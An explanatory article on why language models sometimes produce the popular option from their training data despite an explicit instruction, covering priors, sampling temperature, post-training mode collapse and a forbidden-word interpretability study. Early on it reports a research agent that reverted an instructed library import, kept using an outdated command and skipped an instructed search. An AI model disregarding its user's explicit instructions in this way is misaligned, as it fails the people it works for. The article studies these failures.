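# When training-data popularity overrides explicit instructions in language models

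## What it means for a popular pattern to override an instruction

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, after training on a very large collection of existing text. It tends to reproduce the ways of doing a task that appear most often in that collection. This is usually fine, but it becomes a problem when a user explicitly asks for a less common approach and the model produces the common one anyway.

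In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe a chain of AI agents they built to carry machine-learning research ideas from first sketch to finished paper with little human help. One idea involved Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers use to study how artificial players coordinate. The model kept writing code for the best-known Hanabi library, DeepMind's hanabi-learning-env, which is no longer maintained. After repeated failures, it was told to use an alternative. It wrote the correct import, but when another error came up, it attributed the error to the new library and changed the import back to the old one.

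The same project produced similar incidents. The coding agent kept using an outdated command for Modal, a cloud computing service, against its instructions and the updated documentation. Trehan and Chopra list bias toward training data among the main failure modes in three of their four attempts. They say they observed these failures but did not count them, so the Hanabi case shows that a popular pattern can override an instruction, but not how often this happens.

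### Tokens, training and sampling

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the user's request, standing instructions from whoever built the application, earlier turns of the conversation, and any files or search results that other software has added.

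Training sets those probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, says this stage uses billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The resulting base model continues text well but is an unreliable assistant. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests. Much of a model's tendency to follow instructions comes from this stage.

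Post-training also creates habits that can override instructions. Breunig, who writes about building software on language models, collects examples under the name "fighting the weights". Early ChatGPT models wrapped their output in friendly explanation even when the user wanted only JSON, a data format that programs read. JSON is common, so rarity in the pretraining text is a poor explanation. Breunig attributes the habit to human trainers, who had taught the model to converse. He also found that ChatGPT's developers had added hidden text after each generated image, with eight instructions, by his count, to stop talking. A stubborn habit is therefore not enough to show that a popular pattern in the pretraining text overrode an instruction.

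The last step is sampling, in which software draws each token at random using the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities as they stand. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This can make a moderate preference look like a fixed rule. For example, if a model gives one library a 90% chance and the only alternative 10%, a temperature of 0.5 turns these figures into 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling, and the first library ends up with a chance of about 99%.

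A single reply is weak evidence of what a model usually chooses. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked each of eight models 100 times for the same starter projects. For a Python web server, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the FastAPI framework in 48% of its replies and the older Flask in 39%. Someone who asked only once would have seen one framework and not known that the split was close. The open-source models, which ran at default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7 compared with 1.0 for the closed ones, showed less variety.

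### Defaults and overrides

A model's prior for an output is the probability it assigns to that output before it receives a particular instruction. A default is what the model does when the user leaves the choice open. An override occurs when the model receives an explicit instruction it could have followed but produces the more common alternative instead.

Suppose a model responds with Python code to both "write a web server" and "write a web server in Go", a programming language less widespread than Python. The first prompt leaves the choice of language to the model, so Python is a default and at worst a poor choice. The same code contradicts the second prompt because the user asked for Go.

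The two prompts measure different quantities, and neither can replace the other. A model might answer the open prompt in Python 99 times out of 100 and still write Go every time a user asks for it. Its compliance rate, the share of replies that satisfy the instruction, would be 100% despite its strong default to Python. Another model with the same default might comply half the time. Distinguishing these models requires prompts that contain the instruction.

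This matters when reading the research, because much of it uses open prompts. Twist and colleagues asked for "the initial python code for a backend API web server", which leaves the library open, and for "the initial code for a high-performance web server", which also leaves the language open. Their finding that models lean heavily on Python and on NumPy, a library for numerical work, is therefore about defaults.

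The high-performance prompt is a harder case because it states a goal and leaves the means to the model. Twist and colleagues consider Python a poor choice for a server that must handle many requests at once. A model that replies in Python has therefore guessed badly about how to reach the goal, but it has not disobeyed an instruction. One could argue that the user had in effect asked for another language, but by that standard every poor design decision would count as an override.

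OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when the user or developer has not specified a preference. Some defaults, such as tone, give way to hints in the context, while others, such as objectivity, give way only to an explicit instruction. OpenAI chose these defaults, but a model can favor a popular library without anyone having chosen that behavior. An explicit request should still override either kind of default, within safety limits, though OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully match the Model Spec.

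Attributing a model's failures to popularity also requires comparing how often it fails to follow requests for popular and less popular options. If it fails to write Go for one in ten users who ask for it, and also fails to write Python for one in ten who ask for that, then it is generally unreliable at following instructions. A higher failure rate for Go than for Python would be evidence that popularity contributes to the failures.

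### Four checks on an alleged override

Users often complain that a model ignored their instructions, which can happen for several more ordinary reasons than an override. A case counts as an override only if the instruction reached the model and was unambiguous, the model was able to do what the user asked, and no higher-ranking instruction forbade it.

Users often cannot tell whether an instruction reached the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, notes that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Instructions can be lost in more ways with coding agents, which are models that read files, edit code and run commands to complete a software task. Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code lists several. A file of standing instructions may sit in a folder the agent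 never loads. An instruction given only in the chat can disappear when the software condenses a long session. If an instruction file in a subfolder is too long, the agent receives only the beginning. In each case the model follows its default because the instruction is missing, but to the user this looks exactly like an override.

Breunig offers useful rules of thumb, but no measurements, for recognizing when a user is fighting the weights. One sign is that the model repeats a mistake while the user keeps changing the instructions. Another is that it acknowledges the mistake and then makes it again. The second is stronger evidence, because a model that can describe the correction has evidently received it.

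To count as overridden, an instruction should be unambiguous. Anthropic recommends "Use 2-space indentation" over "Format code properly" because a reader can verify the first. It also warns that when two instruction files disagree, Claude may follow either. Under OpenAI's rules, a later message supersedes an earlier one of the same rank, so an earlier instruction may no longer apply. If a user asks for Go and later pastes in a Python example with the words "do it like this", the request is no longer clear, and a Python reply is weak evidence of an override.

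A model may fail to follow an instruction because it is unable to. For example, if a library was released after the model's training ended, a model without documentation or internet access has no information about how to use it. OpenAI treats inability as a legitimate reason for not following an instruction, provided the assistant says so. Long lists of requirements can also cause failures. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that adding requirements to a prompt could reduce performance by 19%. A sensible control is to give the same model only the disputed instruction, on a small task. If it still cannot produce working code, it lacks the necessary knowledge.

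A model may ignore a user's instruction because a higher-ranking instruction forbids it. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own fixed rules at the top, then system messages, then developers who build applications on its models, then users. Suppose a company deploys a coding assistant with a developer's instruction to write only Python. A user who asks for Go gets Python because the developer's instruction outranks the user's, and the user may well not have seen the developer's message.

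The Hanabi case meets these tests fairly well, but not perfectly. The instruction to use another library almost certainly reached the model, since the correct import was in the code before the model removed it. It is less certain that the instruction was still in context when the model removed the import, because Trehan and Chopra report elsewhere that their agents lost track of earlier decisions as sessions grew. They also paraphrase the instruction, so its clarity is hard to judge. A related instruction told the model to search for the most recent version of a library but named no replacement. The model skipped the search and installed a specific version of the DeepMind library, which more clearly disobeyed the instruction to search than any instruction about which library to use.

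The evidence is weakest on ability. The model could write the right import line, but it may not have been able to write a whole working program around a less familiar library, and Trehan and Chopra concluded that agents doing this work need internet access to fetch current information. On rank, their account mentions nothing that forbade the alternative. The agent had a general aim of getting the experiment to run, and it changed the import while trying to fix an error, but that aim does not cancel a specific instruction about how to reach it. This is probably an override, though what the model knew is uncertain. Trehan and Chopra are also cautious about the cause, writing that the patterns were "presumably memorized".

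### Why a strong prior is often useful

A model without strong priors would be tiresome to use, because people leave out most of what they want. Yang and colleagues call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions) and checked how often models met each one when the prompt did and did not state it. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was highest, at 70.7%, for formatting requirements and lowest, at 22.9%, for requirements that apply only in certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

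Stating the requirement still helped. Accuracy was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt left it out. A model's prior can be a good guess at an unstated requirement, but it can change when developers update the model. After updates, performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

For software, choosing the popular option has merits. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that models mostly import third-party libraries that are popular, well established and permissively licensed (reusable with few conditions). Twist and colleagues worry about the effects of such preferences, but they grant that well-maintained libraries often make generated code more reliable and more likely to run, and that shared tools make code easier to move between systems. Someone who asks for a web server with no other requirements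 is probably well served by a framework that thousands of people have already debugged.

But the same prior is present when a user wants something unusual, and the instruction then has to outweigh it. The Hanabi episode involved models from 2025, and newer experience suggests that agents can follow unusual instructions. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, the programmer Willison (2026) tells coding agents to read the help text of tools he has only just written, and reports excellent results. He finds that agents also cope well with private codebases whose libraries cannot have been in the training data. This is one expert's experience, without a count of failures, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that recent agents routinely override a clear request when they have documentation available.

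Willison sets aside which tools a model recommends when the user has not chosen. Those recommendations raise a separate question about whether models make popular tools more popular, which they could do without overriding any instruction. If most users leave the choice open and models keep recommending the same few tools, those tools gain users, and the new users write more of the code used to train the next models. Whether this results in lock-in, in which a product keeps its lead because it leads, depends on how strong the feedback loop is and how easily users can get a different tool by asking for one.

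## How frequency in the training data becomes a default

Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce the proportions of its training text. A library used in 70% of the examples should therefore appear in about 70% of the replies. A default that appears in 99% of replies needs a further explanation, and the two main candidates are post-training and the way software samples from the model.

### From counts to probabilities

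Pretraining scores each prediction with a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 70% of similar passages in the training text continue with library A and 30% with library B. If the model gives A the probability q, its average loss on those passages is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so q = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61. It rises to 0.76 if the model gives A a probability of 90%, and to 1.39 at 99%, because the passages that continue with B then add much more to the loss.

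The model learns how often A follows similar passages, which can differ from A's overall share of the corpus. For example, the most common library overall may be less common than a rival in code for one specialised purpose, and a well-trained model can learn both facts.

Real models may well come close to this optimum. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, imagine a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, and they argue that such an easy improvement should already have happened during pretraining. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy, but instruction-tuned versions were not reliably calibrated. These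 tests concern correct answers, not popular libraries, and part of the proposed mechanism is still a conjecture, but the same loss function applies to both.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove a limit on how much the variety of a well-trained model's answers can differ from the variety in the data. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For the 70/30 split this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a model that always chose A would score 1. The gap between the model's collision probability and the data's is at most the square root of the model's excess loss, the amount by which its average loss exceeds the lowest achievable, so the gap approaches zero as the excess loss does.

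With limited data, a model's output can be more or less varied than people's. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with human programmers on the same coding problems. The typical similarity between two programs from the same model ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human figure. Further training on human solutions brought both the more varied and the less varied models closer to the human level.

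### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, is the simplest way to lose the minority option. It produces A every time whether A's probability is 70% or 51%.

Sharpening is the milder version. It is the calculation behind a low sampling temperature, written with a general power g:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^g / Σⱼ pⱼ^g

At g = 2, the 70/30 split becomes 0.49 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum gives A 84.5%. At g = 5, A gets 98.6%. Sharpening never changes which option leads, and it leaves an exact tie unchanged. On the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), sharpening multiplies A's lead over B by g.

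For a temperature T, g is 1/T, and the software applies the formula to each token. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) gives greedy decoding as the limit when T approaches 0. The effect builds up over a program with many choices. The last column below gives the chance that the majority option wins all five of five independent choices, each with a 70/30 split.

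| Power g | Temperature | Share of A | All five choices conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 84.5% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 98.6% | 93% |
| No limit | Approaching 0 | 100% | 100% |

A model could write an entirely conventional program nine times in ten even though only one in six programs in its training data was entirely conventional.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proved that, for answers longer than one token, sharpening each token is different from sharpening whole answers. Suppose a model starts 45% of its programs with library A and 55% with library B. It always continues the A programs the same way, but splits the B programs evenly between two continuations. At g = 2, sharpening each token raises B's share to 60%. Sharpening whole programs instead raises A's share to 57%, because A's single version, at 45%, is more common than either version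 of B, at 27.5%. The most popular option can therefore depend on whether we count first steps or complete answers.

### Typicality bias in post-training

An operator can change the temperature setting, but post-training alters the model's own probabilities, so the effect of post-training remains at temperature 1. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety "mode collapse" because the mode is the most likely value in a distribution.

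*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of a model's default toward typical text to the people who rate its answers. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this preference into their work, the model learns to produce typical text even where being typical doesn't make it better. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

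They write the reward for an answer as its true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, with a noise term that later cancels. The base model's probability stands in for how typical the text is, and α measures the strength of the bias. Preference training then maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The standard solution to that problem multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(reward/β). The typicality part of the reward contributes a factor of p^(α/β), where p is the base probability, and so the trained model's probability is proportional to

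p^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness/β)

This is the sharpening formula again, with g = 1 + α/β, multiplied by a factor for real quality. The quality factor can outweigh typicality when one answer is clearly better, but typicality decides when several answers are equally good. Many software choices are probably close to ties, since several libraries will often work.

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ratings, in which both answers to a prompt had the same correctness score. They then checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. In four other preference datasets,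 the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

The bias looks real, but its size is less certain. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more typical and more helpful. The four additional datasets had no general control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of them, so those ratings do not directly reflect human psychology. With α at 0.57, the formula would give g = 2 for a β of 0.57 and g = 5 for a β of about 0.14. These values are only illustrations, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the whole answer.

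### Narrow example answers

Typicality bias also cannot account for most of the collapse in Zhang and colleagues' test of training stages. They had versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented model, continue poems, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training.

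*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to the example answers used in fine-tuning, which cover a much narrower range of content than the pretraining text. In its experiments, the models that fitted those examples most closely produced the least varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further. Larger models lost more variety, although they had been more varied before fine-tuning. This fits the result from Skobelev and colleagues. Fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety of the fine-tuning data, which helps if the data are as varied as human work and hurts otherwise.

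*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) offers the clearest comparison, testing three lines of the open model Olmo 3, all trained from the same base model, on 15 tasks. One line learned from the written-out reasoning of only two other models and lost 62% of its variety in meaning at that stage. A second line, trained on examples from more sources, lost 38% at the same stage and another 23% in preference training. The third skipped both stages, went straight to reinforcement learning, and kept 93%. All three lines shared the same pretraining corpus, so how often something appears in that corpus cannot explain the differences.

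Some of the decline in variety came from eliminating wrong answers. On a set of short Python problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the decline remained when they compared correct programs alone. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Verbalized sampling is a prompt that asks for several answers, such as five, each with a probability. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so a request for one joke produces a very familiar joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes produces a varied set. A user can also reach less common options by asking for answers with a probability below 10%.

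In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request. After preference training, Tulu 3 kept about 67% of the base model's variety with the method and 24% without it. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet name US states with probabilities, the average probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public training corpus. The method uses more tokens, and weaker models sometimes write worse answers with it.

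It is less clear that the probabilities cause the improvement. In Zhang and colleagues' human study, people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01, so asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the gain. For stories, a plain list barely helped, but adding probabilities did.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later tested the method on simple questions with many valid answers and found it no better, and sometimes worse, than asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the method's original prompt covered 77.6% of the valid ones, while the plain request covered 92.8%. Much of that gap probably comes from where the instructions were placed, since the plain request covered only 76.3% when it was in the system message. Springer and colleagues also found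 that asking for several stories at once increased variety but did not restore it to the base model's level.

The stated probabilities should also be treated cautiously as evidence of a model's prior. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews work in which models were overconfident and their probabilities for competing answers often added up to more than 100%. The method still has modest practical value for someone choosing a library, because a list can include alternatives that a single answer would leave out. But it only addresses defaults, and provides no evidence about whether a model will obey a user who has already named the alternative.

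### An experiment that changed the frequencies

The evidence so far links frequency to preference through theory and correlation. A direct test has to change how often a model sees a form and then measure how its preferences change. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, did this with English grammar. People say "she donated the books to the library" but rarely "she donated the library the books", although the second pattern works with "give". According to a linguistic theory called statistical preemption, speakers learn to avoid the alternative by repeatedly hearing the usual form.

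Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, on 20 verbs. For ten of the verbs, they changed the balance of the two forms in 5,000 sentences of additional training text, and the other ten served as controls. They measured how much lower a probability the model gave the unusual form than the usual one, in bits per word, where one bit means half the probability. They averaged the results over five training runs.

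| Condition | Change to the added text | Gap before | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Usual form three times as frequent | 0.94 | +0.73 |
| Attenuated | Both forms equally frequent | 0.91 | −0.43 |
| Reversed | Unusual form three times as frequent | 0.93 | −0.29 |
| Control | Balanced text for other verbs | 0.96 | +0.03 |

Frequency therefore causes preference, at least in this model, but the usual form gained much more from extra examples than the unusual one did. Tripling either form changes the ratio between them by the same factor, so a model that tracked only this ratio should have moved equally far in both directions. In the reversed condition, the model still preferred the usual form by about 0.64 bits.

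Guo and colleagues take the asymmetry as a sign that an established form actively blocks its rival. They also acknowledge a simpler possibility, that pretraining had already favoured the usual form and the new sentences ran counter to that preference. If so, a few thousand examples of a less common option may not undo a preference learned in pretraining.

*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) raises two objections to the blocking interpretation. First, the measure compares the two forms, so extra examples of the usual form widen the gap even if the unusual form becomes no less likely. Second, fine-tuning a finished model cannot show how the model acquired its preference.

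Wang and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on conversations between children and their carers. In some versions they removed sentences such as "she made him laugh", and in others they removed the same number of other sentences with "laugh". If the usual form blocked "she laughed him", removing it should have made that error more likely. The error became less likely for most of their six verbs, apparently because the models treated the two forms as related and learned about one from the other. They saw signs of blocking, generally weak, only when they removed the usual form for every verb.

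This criticism is consistent with the basic causal result that more examples of one form increase the model's preference for it over the other. But it undermines the stronger idea that each example of a popular form makes the rare one less acceptable. Nobody has tested software in this way, but if the same holds there, a popular library's documentation might even help a model write code for a similar but less popular library.

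### Where the frequency account runs out

All of this is hard to apply to commercial models because outsiders do not know what text they were trained on, so researchers use public datasets as stand-ins. Zhang and colleagues compared Claude's answers with RedPajama, and Guo and colleagues used the Pile for every model except OLMo, whose training data are public. Comparing Python's share of model output with its share of public code has the same weakness.

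Developers also filter their data, remove duplicates and train on some sources more often than others. If a developer deleted half of A's documents as duplicates and used each of B's twice, A's lead of 70 to 30 would become a deficit of 35 to 60, and someone counting public documents would expect the wrong default.

The age of the training data may matter too. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong reports that in 88 responses about managing an application's state, Claude Code picked the newer library Zustand 57 times and never picked Redux. Redux has had years longer to accumulate code and tutorials, so a default based on frequency alone would probably favour it. Ong attributes the result to more recent training data, but he did not examine those data, and his company sells this kind of benchmark to toolmakers.

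Finally, some habits come from post-training alone, like the chattiness that Breunig attributes to ChatGPT's human trainers. The benchmark Inverse IFEval consists of instructions that go against such habits. The best way to tell whether a habit comes from pretraining or post-training is to give the same open-ended prompt to an assistant and its base model. If the base model splits 70/30 between two answers and the assistant splits 99/1, post-training sharpened the preference. If the base model already splits 99/1, the pretraining data are the likelier cause. Outside researchers can run this test on open models such as Olmo, but companies rarely release the base models behind their commercial assistants.

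## How an instruction competes with a strong default inside the model

An instruction to do something uncommon has to lower the probability of the model's default. How hard this is depends on how strong the default was, and the log-odds scale gives a simple way to work it out. Suppose that an instruction subtracts a fixed amount s from the log-odds of the common answer. If that answer had probability p before, its new probability p′ satisfies

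ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − s

Subtracting s from the log-odds is the same as dividing the odds by e^s, which is about 20 when s = 3. A prior of 0.60 means odds of 1.5 to 1, which fall to 0.075 to 1, or a probability of about 0.07. A prior of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which fall only to about 5 to 1, or a probability of about 0.83. The same instruction would therefore nearly eliminate a 60% default but leave a 99% default in place in about five replies out of six.

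On this account, sharpening makes unusual requests harder to satisfy. An instruction that would cut a 70% default to about 10% would cut it only to about 77% if post-training had already sharpened that default to 98.6%.

This log-odds model is an approximation, and it could be wrong in at least two ways. There is evidence that the prior loses some of its weight once the instruction is present, and that the same instruction is much stronger in some prompts than in others.

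### How much weight the prior keeps

Bayes' rule combines a prior belief with new evidence by adding them on the log-odds scale. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether language models behave this way. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers from a personality it would rarely adopt, such as a narcissist's, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in character. The probability rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, as expected if each example adds to the log-odds. They also pushed the model's internal state directly towards the personality, and the effect of this added to the effect of the examples. Their formula's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. However, the experiment used examples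 rather than instructions, and later examples added less than earlier ones.

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran a more direct test. They measured the probabilities a model gave to different answers to a problem, then added a message proposing a wrong answer. For 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, they might add that a calculator showed 137. If the log-odds model is right, plotting the log-odds after the message against the log-odds before it should give a straight line with a slope of 1.

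For nine models doing arithmetic, the graph was very close to a straight line, but the slope was between 0.20 and 0.65. The formula therefore needs a weight w on the prior:

new log-odds = w × prior log-odds − s

The table compares the full weight with a weight of 0.5, using s = 3 throughout.

| Prior for the common answer | After the instruction, w = 1 | After the instruction, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
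| 60% | 7% | 6% |
| 90% | 31% | 13% |
| 99% | 83% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 61% |

A weight below 1 shrinks the common answer's lead, so the strongest defaults would be easier to displace than the simple formula predicts, though still harder to displace than weak ones.

The weight also depended on whether the proposed answer came from a user's message (0.30 to 0.85) or a software tool (0.00 to 0.44), so the models relied less on their prior when a tool disagreed with them than when a user did. The value of s also varied and was usually far above 3. Depending on the model, the message added between 7 and 36 to the log-probability of the proposed answer.

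These messages proposed an answer but did not order the model to use it, so the numbers may not apply to instructions. Kawada and Kellis also found that, on logic problems, models used 93 to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Recognising a wrong answer is evidently a separate ability from avoiding it, so asking a model whether it has understood a rule may not show whether it will follow it.

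### A test with forbidden words

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested actual instructions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It used 2,500 prompts, each with a single expected one-word answer. They included idioms missing their last word, facts such as the capital of France, everyday knowledge and some deliberately surreal sentences. Each prompt had two versions. The first asked for exactly one English word, and the second added an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana sampled 16 replies to the second version of each prompt, or 40,000 in total.

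Rana calls the strength of the default "semantic pressure", or P₀. It is the probability that the first word of the answer is the expected word X when nothing forbids it:

P₀ = Σᵥ P(v) × P(the word ends after v)

The sum runs over the ways of writing X, which vary in capitalization and in whether they have a leading space. The second factor stops "Parisian" from counting as "Paris". P₀ is the prior for the forbidden word, measured directly from the model.

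The model used the forbidden word more often when P₀ was higher. Rana fitted this curve, in which σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability:

violation rate = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

It gives a violation rate of about 5% at P₀ = 0, 17% at P₀ = 0.5 and 45% at P₀ = 1. In the raw data, the model broke the rule in 5% of replies where P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% where it was at least 0.8.

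A stronger default makes violations more likely, but the rate rises much more gently than a fixed subtraction predicts. With s = 3, the violation rate should be almost zero at P₀ = 0.01, 5% at 0.5 and 83% at 0.99, but Rana's curve gives 5%, 17% and 45%. A prior with a weight below 1 would produce this gentler rise. The curve's coefficient of 2.76 is not that weight, because Rana fitted the curve to P₀ rather than to its log-odds. Converting the curve's values at those three points to log-odds gives a slope of about 0.3, which is within the range that Kawada and Kellis found for suggested answers.

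That agreement may be partly a coincidence of averaging across prompts. The overall violation rate is 44%, but the data are more consistent with the model breaking the rule nearly always on some prompts and almost never on others than with it breaking the rule nearly half the time on every prompt.

### Why the same instruction works on some prompts and fails on others

To compare prompts, Rana counted each one as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word, which gave 624 failures and 1,876 successes. Rana measured suppression as P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability of the forbidden word without the instruction and P₁ is its probability with the instruction.

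Among prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90, almost to zero, in the 465 successes, but by only 0.19 in the 438 failures. The defaults were about equally strong in both groups, so no single value of s can describe the instruction's effect on both.

Part of this gap follows from the definitions. A prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word is still likely, so failures must show less suppression than successes. The same caution applies to failures where P₀ was below 0.2. The instruction raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average in these cases, but a word that starts out unlikely can hardly become the model's top choice without a rise. The definitions do not explain why 62 of the 1,004 prompts with low P₀ failed at all, so an instruction not to use a word sometimes makes a model more likely to use it.

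Rana then looked for the point inside the model where successes and failures diverge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, each adding to a running internal state. Researchers can convert that state into word probabilities after any layer, as if the model had to answer at once. The forbidden word had almost no probability in any condition up to layer 21, then emerged in layers 22 to 27. Without the instruction, its final probability was 0.94 on the high-pressure prompts where the instruction would later fail and 0.93 on those where it would succeed. With the instruction, it was 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes.

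In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, such as the instruction, while the feed-forward network transforms the information at the current position. In the last layer, the feed-forward network pushed towards the forbidden word by 12.4 units on the model's internal log scale in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention pushed against it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Failures therefore differed from successes more in how strongly the feed-forward network promoted the word than in how strongly attention opposed it.

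These are correlations, so Rana also intervened with activation patching. This method involves running the model on the prompt with the instruction, but replacing its internal state at one layer with the state from the run without the instruction. If the answer changes, that layer was carrying some of the instruction's effect. Rana patched the position where the model produces its answer, for 125 successes and 125 failures.

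Patching layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In successes, patching layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, and patching layer 27 raised it by 0.38. The layer 27 increase was bound to be large, because replacing the final state restores the answer the model would have given without the instruction. The results for layers 24 and 25 are more informative, since patching either one raised the probability by no more than 0.07. After those patches, the remaining layers could still attend to the instruction elsewhere in the prompt and suppress the word again, so most of the suppression seems to happen at the very end.

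In the typical failure, which had a high P₀, the instruction reduced the word's probability, but not by enough. Patching the late layers in failures lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the instruction had been promoting the word. However, Rana chose equal numbers of prompts from each range of P₀, so failures with a low P₀ had twice the weight in this result that they have among failures as a whole.

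### An explanation that failed a base-rate check

Rana tested whether these failures occur because naming a word draws the model's attention to it. The sign of this "priming" was more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". It appeared in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so it cannot explain why the instruction fails. The first version of the paper had not measured the rate among successes.

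A more direct sign of priming is an increase in the forbidden word's probability when the instruction is added. This happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so it partly distinguishes the two. In another 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but the model still produced the word. In the remaining third, the instruction barely changed the probability.

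These results all come from one small model. The curve fits the averages for five ranges of P₀ well (R² = 0.93), but a comparable measure of fit for individual replies is only 0.165. The strength of a default therefore helps predict the failure rate over many prompts, but is much less useful for predicting whether the model will fail on a particular one.

The task is also unusually hard, because forbidding "Paris" as the capital of France leaves no correct one-word answer, and the model has to choose between obeying and being right. When a user forbids a popular software library, several others would usually work, so a model might well comply more often even if its default were equally strong.

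### When the prompt contradicts a memorised fact

P₀ measures how strong a default is but not where it came from. Studies of factual questions examine the role of frequency more directly, because researchers can estimate how often a country or person appears in text. An early example, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), used 14,000 questions and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Models answered more accurately about popular subjects, and larger models improved mainly on those subjects. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, GPT-3 was right 19% of the time, compared with 16% for a model with 6 billion parameters.

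If models remember popular facts better, those facts may also be harder to override. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested this with 62,992 prompts, made by combining 248 countries with other countries' capitals. Each prompt stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. The paper mainly tested the Pythia series, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, whose training text is public and could be searched for each name. It also tested the GPT-2 series.

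The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the models gave its real capital. Larger models also gave the real capital more often, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones. This fits the idea that frequency strengthens a default.

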